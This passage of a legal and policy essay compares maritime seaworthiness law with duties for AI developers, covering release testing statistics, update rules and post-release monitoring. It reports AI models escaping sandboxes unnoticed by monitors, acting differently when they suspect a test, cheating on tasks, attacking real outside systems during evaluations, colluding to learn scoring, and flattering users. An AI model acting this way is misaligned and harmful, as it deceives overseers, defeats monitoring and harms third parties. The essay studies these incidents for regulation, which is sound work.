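A release check can cover some later changes in users, tools and attacks. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users quickly got it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The company had not expected this but could have tested for it, since hostile users are normal on the public internet. Sea law would probably treat such a failure as present at departure. The classic statement of the prudent owner test refers to "all the probable circumstances" of the voyage, and a careful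 developer should likewise prepare for probable users. A release check cannot cover an attack that nobody has yet invented or a tool that does not yet exist.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has measured how a safeguard can weaken in this way, though in a simulation rather than in live use. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. The figures below come from a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, earlier models escaped without triggering an alarm in fewer than 15%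 of attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 45%.

The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The monitor also caught nearly all the cases in which escape needed the most complicated actions. Even so, if a company approved this kind of monitor when the earlier models were the best available, the monitor could be less effective a year later even though nobody had changed it.

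AI systems sometimes behave more safely in use than in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compares how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did better in real use. A release check can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is. This also counts against a release-only rule, which could keep a useful system off the market as a result.

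New knowledge is the hardest of the four for a release check, because nobody can apply a standard that does not yet exist. The law on charts is an example of how such a standard can rise. In 1943 an American court held that a ship with uncorrected charts was seaworthy, because it carried the notices the crew needed to correct them in time. The 1999 guidelines on passage planning call for a plan of the whole route, from berth to berth, before departure. A ship that sailed today with uncorrected paper charts would risk being found unseaworthy, even if it carried the notices.

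The departure rule works fairly well for ships as standards rise, because a ship makes a new voyage every few weeks and a court judges each departure by what was known at the time. But if a developer releases a model once and leaves it in service for five years, a court applying the same rule would still judge it in the fifth year by what careful developers knew at release.

People may also disagree about what new knowledge implies. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the tool's results and argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. Relying on the same data, the developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending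 whatever the defendant's race. Under a duty to respond to new knowledge, the developer, and eventually a court, would have to decide which measure a careful developer should adopt.

### What 10,000 clean runs rule out

Even for hidden faults, the number of runs limits what a test can establish. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and sees no failure. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is almost exactly 3 in 10,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 divided by n after n runs without a failure.

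If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 3,000 failures a day. The test cannot rule out a number that high with the usual degree of confidence, though the true number could be zero. The table shows how likely a clean test is at several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 10,000 runs | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
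|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 10 |

The test is very likely to expose a model that fails once in a thousand uses. It will usually miss one that fails once in a hundred thousand, a rate that would still mean 100 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure, which is as many runs as the public would make in three days.

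Scale matters far less for ships than for released AI models. A fleet that makes 1,000 voyages a year and fails on 3 in 10,000 of them will have about one failure every three years. A survey that leaves that much uncertainty may be adequate for a shipping company, but the same uncertainty about a popular model could mean thousands of failures on the first day.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and are a fair sample of what users will do. Rao and colleagues give good reason to doubt the second assumption. An attacker who finds a request that gets round a safeguard will deliberately repeat it and tell others, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common in a week.

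However, testing can reveal more than these figures suggest, because skilled testers choose the requests most likely to cause trouble instead of sampling at random. 500 well-chosen attempts may reveal more than 10,000 ordinary ones. But testers learn mostly about the dangers they thought of, and their results don't give a failure rate for everyday use. A sensible release standard would probably require both random and targeted testing, and more of it when the expected use is larger or the possible harm is worse, since 3,000 wrong doses a day would be unacceptable even if 3,000 misspelt names would only be a nuisance.

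### Models that suspect a test

A ship's hull stays the same when a surveyor inspects it, but some products behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, a scandal that Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a warning about benchmarks. Volkswagen's engineers built in that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model can detect signs of a test without anyone having intended it, perhaps because test tasks tend to be tidier or more contrived than real ones.

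To check whether a model suspects it is being evaluated, researchers examine the reasoning text that many models write before they act and the model's internal activity, which can show signs that the text does not. The latest British figures accompany *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a figure of about 29% for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. The two percentages come from different tests, so the difference between them does not reliably measure change.

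A model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so what matters for a release standard is how often the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The pseudonymous commentator cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws a partial answer from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

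One small experiment does measure the effect of telling a model that its task is part of a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a companion to Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and its author calls it tentative. Still, an inspector who had seen only the runs with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of almost five.

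Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially, with correct and wrong purposes moving success rates in opposite directions. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line stated both that this was a test and that it measured behaviour. If so, testers should worry less about whether a model can detect a test and more about whether it can infer what they are looking for.

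Suppose, as a worst case, that the model suspects a test in 96% of the 10,000 clean runs described earlier, and that its behaviour in those runs is no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Only 400 informative runs remain. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 400, or up to 75,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. The evidence does not support disregarding the other runs entirely, because suspecting a test often does not change a model's behaviour, but no one yet knows how much weight they should get.

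A bad result keeps most of its value as evidence even when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software supplied to them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

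A release standard could take account of this difference. A serious failure in testing would be enough to hold a model back, whatever its reasoning included about the test. If the model passed, the developer would also have to report two things that a surveyor's certificate doesn't need to include. These are how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and what happened when testers made the task look more real.

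### Whether a continuing duty invites early release

Some people may fear that a duty to repair will make developers careless about release. If the law requires them to fix faults later, they can release an unfinished system and let the public find the problems. Competition makes this a practical concern. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies have strong reasons to release quickly and delay careful evaluation.

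Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules keeps the carrier's duty to make the ship seaworthy at departure and adds a duty to keep it seaworthy during the voyage. A carrier that carelessly sends out a ship with a leaking hatch is in breach when the ship leaves, even if it promises to mend the hatch at sea. Under an AI law on the same pattern, a developer that released a system too early would be liable for harm from faults it should have found, as it would be under a release-only rule, and it would also be liable if it then failed to repair them. On paper, at least, the continuing duty would never reduce a developer's liability for releasing too early.

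A continuing duty could still weaken the check at release through the rule that excuses defects a crew can easily fix, such as an open porthole within reach. The developer of a hosted model can change it within hours, so its lawyers might argue that almost every fault is as easy to fix as the porthole and that almost nothing counts as a defect at release. If courts accepted this, the check would be weaker because the developer could cite its continuing duty as proof that it would make the repair.

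That argument leaves out the UK Supreme Court's condition that the repair should be likely to come before any danger does. A sailor can see the weather turning, but a developer often learns of a fault because it has already harmed someone, and with millions of users that can happen within minutes of release. The excuse should therefore cover only faults that the developer already knows about and has firm arrangements to correct before they can hurt anyone. To be safe, drafters could write this limit into the statute.

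Officials may also apply the law differently from how it is written. A regulator with a small staff might inspect releases less closely if it expected to catch problems later. Separate funding for release inspections and later monitoring would be sensible.

Releasing a model early can be a careful choice, because some faults appear only in use. A developer may reasonably give the model to a few hundred people who know it is experimental, study the results and then widen access. This is closer to a sea trial than to a voyage with passengers' goods on board. A standard that treated every release alike would discourage this caution, so the care required at release should depend on how many people the system could reach and whether the developer could still withdraw it.

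## When a duty for AI would begin and end

The *CMA CGM Libra* left Xiamen on a known date, so the court could assess the ship's condition on that day. An AI service often has no single release date. A developer may test a model with its own staff, then with outside testers and a few hundred customers, before offering it to everyone. It may then alter the model every few weeks without changing the name customers see. The end date can be just as unclear. One business may move to a newer version while another keeps the old one, and people may go on using copies of an open-weight model for years after the developer stops working on it.

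A law that put a duty on the developer would therefore have to specify three things that maritime law can mostly take for granted: the event that starts the duty, the changes that require a new check, and the event that ends the duty.

### Stages of a voyage

Girvin (2017), in *The Obligation of Seaworthiness*, explains that under English common law the carrier's absolute promise of seaworthiness applied only at fixed moments. The ship had to be fit to receive the cargo and lie safely in harbour when loading began, and fit for the sea when it sailed. If the voyage fell into natural parts, such as a river passage followed by an ocean crossing, the ship had to be fit at the start of each part.

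Many of the disputes were about fuel. In the *Vortigern*, decided in 1899, a steamer had taken on too little coal to reach Suez, and the crew had to burn its cargo of copra (dried coconut). Under the resulting rule, a ship had to have enough fuel at each stop to reach the next usual fuelling port.

The American judge Hand explained in *The Steel Navigator* (1928) that dividing a voyage into stages let the shipowner postpone some of the preparation but added no new duties. Read literally, the promise of seaworthiness would have required a ship to leave its first port ready for every later leg, and the stages spared the owner that expense. The standard was still fitness for the voyage as planned at the outset, so the rule is narrower than it looks as a model for checking an AI system at every update.

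The ship in that case had left Batavia, now Jakarta, to load latex at Singapore in a tank at one end of the hull, but the latex order fell through. At Calcutta the ship was out of trim and needed ballast water in the same tank, whose manhole covers nobody had fastened. Hand held that this was a fault in managing the ship and did not make it unseaworthy, because the need for ballast depended on cargo picked up along the way. The claim failed. A developer seldom knows at release what it will change six months later, so a similar rule for AI would leave out many of the updates that most need checking.

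The Privy Council found a deeper problem with stages in *Maxine Footwear*, the 1959 case about the acetylene torch. The carrier argued that its duty under the Hague Rules applied only at the start of loading and the start of the voyage. According to the CML CMI Database, an online collection of maritime case summaries, the judges thought fixed moments made sense for an absolute promise, but they would have found it surprising if a duty of reasonable care "ceased as soon as loading began, only to reappear later". Lawyers still discuss whether stages survive under the Rules when a ship leaves an intermediate port. *Doctrine of stages under the Hague and the Hague-Visby Rules*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, raises this question about a 1962 decision.

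The Privy Council's point also applies to AI. It would be odd to expect a developer to be careful on the day of each update but let it ignore what happens between updates. Checks at set moments are easier to prove and plan for, though, and a law can require both these checks and continuing care, as charters already do. The charter in *Adamastos Shipping Co. Ltd. v. Anglo-Saxon Petroleum Co. Ltd* (1959) covered a series of voyages and required the owner to provide a fit ship and keep it fit. Girvin describes a modern oil charter, Shellvoy 6, under which the owner must take care of the hull, equipment and crew throughout the service and, before each loaded voyage, take care that the ship is fit for the particular cargo.

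### Planned changes and substantial modifications

The European Union's AI Act treats updates in nearly the opposite way from the doctrine of stages. It applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to "high-risk" ones, such as those that identify travellers by their faces at a border. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that it meets the Act's requirements. As Ferrario (2026) explains in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, if the provider later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the system as a new one that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider specified and assessed in advance does not have this effect.

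| Event | Stages at common law | EU rule for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| A change planned from the outset | The ship must be fit at the start of the new stage | No new assessment if the first one covered the change |
| An unplanned change | Usually a matter of managing the ship | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |
| Conditions change but the ship or system does not | No new check before the next stage | No new assessment, though the provider must monitor the system |

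The EU approach suits software better because it focuses on unexpected events, but it is untried. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

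Some systems keep learning in use, and the provider may limit this learning without being able to predict its course. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not yet addressed whether gradual drift within such limits counts as "foreseen". If such drift counts, a provider could avoid new assessments by describing the limits broadly at the start. If it doesn't, a system that learns every day might need a new assessment at almost any time.

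*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares the EU rule with a more detailed US arrangement for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make (such as retraining the model), the procedure it will follow, and the results a new version must achieve. If the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it can make those changes without another marketing submission.

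In effect, the FDA is approving versions that do not exist yet, and the same training procedure can produce a good version one month and a poor one the next. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a system for reading scans every month, and one version in twenty falls short of the required accuracy. There is then about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) that at least one version falls short during a year. The plan protects patients only if the manufacturer tests every version and holds back the ones that fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that developers should also state in advance how often their procedure misses the target. A regulator could then judge the procedure as well as its latest version.

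Checks on updates can also delay repairs. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes corrective action after a system has gone on sale, and updates that respond to newly observed failures, among the changes that bear on conformity assessment under the EU Act. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault should not have to leave it in place while it prepares a new assessment. It would help to plan for likely repairs in the first assessment and to let providers return to a version that has already passed. For unexpected faults, the law could allow an urgent repair first and require the full assessment soon afterwards.

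### When an updated system is still the same system

Under the EU rule, someone has to decide whether an updated system is still the one that passed. Ferrario gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month. The provider also adds limits meant to reduce disparities by age and a feature that explains the results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and some no longer trust it.

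Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the standards it is supposed to meet (for accuracy, fairness and so on) and the overall level at which it meets them. The triage software fails this test unless the provider had planned the changes in advance, because the new limits and explanations alter the standards. Since a regulator cannot respond to every small change in every measure, Ferrario proposes combining the measures into a few broad levels, like the star ratings for car safety, and considering a new assessment when a system drops to a lower level.

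A combined rating is convenient, but it can hide a serious decline in one measure. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall in one measure if the others stayed high. That may be reasonable for the quality of explanations, but not if the software had begun to send more patients with heart attacks to the low-priority queue. Some measures would therefore need their own minimum.

General-purpose models are harder still, because they have no single function to hold constant. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds it unclear how much change turns one model into another. It describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes by the technique used. They would count new standing instructions or light retraining as insubstantial, and heavier retraining or training on human feedback as substantial.

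A line drawn at substantial modification is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a deployer might adapt a model through prompts instead of retraining it, to argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect were the same. The deployer has a strong motive to do this, because substantially modifying a high-risk system can make the deployer responsible for the provider's obligations.

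Courts applying the seaworthiness duty rarely have to decide whether an altered ship is still the same ship. An owner can replace the engine, the crew and much of the hull, and the court still asks whether the ship was fit to sail. A continuing duty for AI would have the same advantage, because the developer would owe a duty of care for whatever system it was running at the time, whether or not it was the one first released. Drafters might still want a formal check after large changes, but misjudging which changes were large would matter less.

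### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A check at each update can miss problems, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter its users, praise poor ideas, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks, as the company explained the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, and later called that the wrong decision. It thought one cause was a new training signal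 based on users' approving or disapproving clicks, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Under Hacker and Holweg's distinction, this update would probably have counted as substantial because it involved training on human feedback. But that classification would only have required another check, and the update had already passed one. A pre-approved plan would have missed the flattery too if nobody had thought to include it among the results to be measured.

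Testing the update for flattery before release might well have stopped it, and OpenAI said it would add such tests. A court could also find that a careful developer would have listened to the expert testers, which would put the company in breach under both an update rule and a continuing duty. The two rules differ over the company's conduct after release. Suppose OpenAI had seen the complaints and left the new version running for another two months. Under an update rule, a court would ask only whether the company had been careful on 25 April, so the delay itself would not be a breach. Under a continuing duty, the court would also ask whether the company had been careful during those two months.

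### Harm during testing

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

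Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model placed a malicious package in a public software repository, putting anyone who might have downloaded it at risk. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that Google's case involved three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

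The affected companies had not agreed to take part in any test. If the model was still unreleased, neither a release standard nor a continuing duty that began at release would have protected them. Even when a model is on sale, a duty to keep the public version safe may not cover an experiment the developer runs on its own computers.

When the duty begins also depends on whether lending a model to an outside tester counts as release. In the British government test described earlier, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while AISI was running it. If lending counts as release, the duty would already apply during such a test, but developers may become reluctant to lend models to the people best placed to find faults in them. If it doesn't, a duty that begins at release would not protect someone harmed during the test.

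The seaworthiness duty seems to offer a solution because it applies "before" the voyage as well as at its beginning. In *Maxine Footwear*, the carrier was liable for the fire even though the ship never left Halifax. So the duty can cover harm done during preparations, even if the voyage never takes place.

However, the Privy Council said only that the period runs from "at least" the beginning of loading, and the Hague Rules do not start to apply much earlier. According to another case summary in the CML CMI Database, the Rules apply from loading to discharge, and the parties are free to agree their own terms for the time before and after. In the case it summarises, the ship never came to port and nobody loaded the goods, so the disputed provision had not begun to apply. Hugging Face was in a weaker position than even that cargo owner, because it had no goods waiting on the quay and no contract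 for the voyage. It was more like the owner of a warehouse that catches fire from a ship under repair, who would have to rely on the general law of negligence.

An AI law that copied the word "before" would therefore also have to protect outsiders and start earlier than the AI equivalent of loading. A suitable starting point would be the first time a developer runs a model that could do serious harm if its isolation failed. Starting when a developer deliberately connects a model to the internet would miss Anthropic's incidents, where the connection was a mistake. With the earlier start, the developer would have to take reasonable care over the isolation itself, and a configuration mistake would resemble the loose nuts on the *Muncaster Castle*. The duty would not cover most small research models, but developers would need some way to estimate a model's abilities before its first full test.

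### Where the duty would end

Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules applies "during the voyage by sea" but does not define the end of the voyage. Tan considers this a serious defect and lists three possible end points suggested by another scholar, Aladwani. The voyage might end when the ship enters the port's geographical and legal area, when it anchors where ships wait for a berth, or when the cargo is unloaded.

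Suppose a ship waits at anchor for ten days because the port is busy, and on the eighth day a neglected valve lets seawater into the hold. If the voyage ended at the port boundary or the anchorage, the seaworthiness duty had already ended. If the voyage ends at discharge, the carrier must show that it took reasonable care of the valve. The difference between these outcomes is smaller than Tan suggests, because the carrier's separate duty to look after the cargo lasts until delivery. Discharge is still the most sensible end point, since the goods depend on the ship for as long as they are on board. But in ordinary speech a voyage ends on arrival, and Girvin cites a 1926 New Zealand decision that the common-law duty does not apply at discharge, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

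For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent to discharge is retirement, when the developer switches the model off. This is a clear end point if the developer withdraws the model everywhere at once, but it may not do so. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained. A duty that lasted until retirement would also give developers a reason to retire older models early, harming businesses that had built on them. The law could require developers to give reasonable notice before retiring a model.

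The end of paid support is more like the end of a charter. Under Shelltime 4, an oil company's standard contract for hiring a tanker for a period, the owner must meet its obligations at delivery and "throughout the Charter period". Both sides know the closing date and can set the price accordingly. The date mattered for the owners of two tankers, the *Elli* and the *Frixos*, who had promised that their ships would comply with the pollution rules as amended from time to time. A requirement for double bottoms or sides came into force before the charters ended, and the owners were in breach because they had not obtained an exemption. A developer with a five-year duty would likewise have to allow for five years of rising standards.

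This end point has a weakness because the developer would choose it. An oil company can bargain over the length of a charter, but an ordinary user cannot bargain over the length of support, and someone the system harms may never have heard of it. Free services have no paid support to end. A legislature that used this date would have to set a minimum period. The date would work best for software that businesses run on their own computers under a contract.

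Finally, the duty could continue until the last copy goes out of use. This would give people the longest protection from faults in open-weight models, but nobody could tell when the duty had ended. Users also retrain and combine the copies, so the developer might have to argue whether a much-altered version was still its model. Insurers would probably struggle to price a duty that might last for decades.

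A developer's duties could end at different times. The duty to monitor and repair a model could end when the developer, after proper notice, stops running or supporting it. A lighter duty to pass on serious warnings could continue for a fixed number of years, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. For an open-weight model, that period could start on the day the developer last published the parameters, a date outsiders can check without tracing copies.

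## How faults are found after release

A developer under a continuing duty could repair only the faults it found. On a ship, the crew find many faults because they are on board. An engineer may hear a pump running roughly, or a sailor may find water in a hold. The crew can find these faults by inspecting the ship and the cargo, and neither they nor the shipowner need to read the cargo owner's letters.

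A hosted model has no crew to notice faults as they appear. Its answers appear on other people's screens, and the developer's staff see them only if the company keeps a record and someone examines it. Checking that the service is running smoothly is little help, because a wrong dose of medicine can look just like a right one. The record also consists largely of what customers wrote, so the developer has to read something close to their private letters to look for faults in its own product.

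### From a conversation to an alarm

The developer of the invented chatbot that answers questions about medicines must first decide what to record. Counts of conversations and error messages would reveal a slow service, but to find a wrong dose someone needs the question and the answer. The record should also identify the version of the model, so that a run of bad answers can be traced to a particular update. This is difficult when parts of a service run on different computers with separate logs, a problem that practitioners described to Rao and colleagues in their study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

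The developer can't read every conversation, so it takes a sample. As in testing before release, a random sample gives an estimate of the overall error rate, while a targeted sample, such as questions about children's doses, will probably find more faults for the same amount of work. Complaints take even less work to gather, but they come only from people who have noticed a problem. Practitioners at the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy users to answer them.

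Someone then has to judge each answer. A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference book, but many questions have no agreed answer or can't be settled until months later. Developers can use a second AI model as the judge, which is fast and cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

The results trigger an alarm when they cross a threshold, such as a set increase over the error rate at release, which the developer must have measured. The alarm must also reach someone who can act on it. A sailor who finds water in the hold tells the master, who can order the pumps on at once, but an analyst who finds a chatbot giving wrong doses may have to persuade another department to take it offline.

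Two episodes at Anthropic show how these steps can fail. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently worsened the answers of its Claude models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

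In spring 2026, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, got worse after three changes. According to InfoQ (2026), neither internal tests nor the staff's own use of the tool caught any of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the decline lasted weeks and that Anthropic was slow to respond to complaints. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full and released the fixes.

In both cases users noticed what the company's tests had missed, so a careful developer should at least read users' complaints and compare them with its test results. But programmers are unusually good at noticing when a programming tool gets worse. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never complain, or may blame the medicine.

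### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST study, published in March 2026, is the broadest account so far of what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. The team began with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from a NIST consortium, including developers, deployers, academics and independent testers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by subject, and the team did the same with passages from the papers, which by then numbered 87. From this work the team identified six kinds of monitoring. The table illustrates them with examples for the invented chatbot.

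| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the doses still correct? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Do answers arrive promptly at busy times? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do patients understand the warnings? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Has someone found a way round the safeguards? |
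| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Does the chatbot keep to the rules on medical advice? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Have many patients stopped consulting pharmacists? |

A developer can be good at one kind and poor at another. The chatbot might answer every question within a second and be very well protected against hackers, while patients misread its warnings. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

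The study's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are "nascent". Participants said they lacked standards for assessing their monitoring. Even "AI incident" has no clear definition, and public databases of incidents each use different criteria. The study collects opinions and published work, and it did not measure how many developers monitor their systems or how many faults they catch. It is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but it can't show how much harm results.

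A duty that courts measure by accepted practice is hard to apply while that practice is unsettled. In the *CMA CGM Libra* case, the judge could rely on passage-planning guidelines that were twelve years old when the ship sailed. A judge deciding today whether a developer had sampled enough conversations would have no guidance as well established. Developers could not be sure they had done enough, and a careless one could argue that no accepted practice required it to do more.

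In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find a similar "lack of stable scientific consensus" about managing the risks of general-purpose AI, though they leave monitoring for later work. They distinguish problems on which experts have not reached a consensus from those where organisations fail to act on an existing one. A court could use the same distinction. Experts may reasonably disagree about how many conversations to sample each week, but a developer needs no new science to record which version gave an answer or to have someone read the complaints. Until better standards exist, a monitoring duty could rest on basics like these and on whether the developer followed its own written plan.

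Official standards would make the duty more certain, but they could go out of date quickly. Manheim and colleagues, quoted in the NIST study, warn that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A standard that set out how to choose a sample size would probably last longer than one that fixed the size.

### Noticing that harm has doubled

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's conversations contains a harmful answer, and that the developer knows this rate from long experience. An update then doubles it to 2 in 10,000. The developer wants a test on a random sample that has only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the usual formula for the sample size is:

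n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With these rates, n is about 80,000.

Reviewers who judge 80,000 conversations should expect about 8 harmful ones at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Those numbers are small enough for chance variation to matter. An alarm set to sound at 13 has about a 6% chance of sounding when the rate has not changed (counts are whole numbers, so the 5% is approximate) and about an 81% chance of detecting the doubling.

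The sample of 80,000 conversations is less than 1% of one day's use, at 10 million conversations a day, so the developer has plenty of records but lacks people to judge them. At two minutes per conversation, the work would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half for one person working full-time. A team of about 40 could finish in eight working days. If the chatbot stayed online in the meantime, it would give about 8,000 more harmful answers than at the old rate.

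The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the developer knows the old rate. A developer that had to estimate that rate would need about 185,000 conversations from before the update and as many from after. Repeating the test would also make a false alarm more likely. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer that ran it every week would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year in which nothing changed.

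Large changes are much easier to find. About 3,000 conversations are enough to detect a tenfold rise, from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, with the same reliability. A small company could check that many, so it would be fair to expect even a small developer to notice a drastic failure soon after an update. Missing a doubling of a very rare fault would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

### A filter that is right 9% of the time

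Developers can reduce the work by having a program check every output. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 flags are correct.

The filter is accurate by most standards, but harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate makes most of its flags false alarms. At 10 million outputs a day, it would raise about 11,000 flags. Checking each for two minutes would take about 46 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

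Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag does little harm if the chatbot only adds "please check this with a pharmacist". But if the company closes the user's account, about ten of every eleven closures will be unjustified.

Using the filter before human review leaves reviewers far fewer conversations to read than the sampling in the first example. Of 80,000 conversations, the filter would pass on only about 88, including nearly all of the 8 harmful ones. The reviewers still have to sort them, because they can't reliably detect a change in harm from the number of flags. If the harm doubled, the total would rise only from about 88 to 96, and it often varies that much by chance.

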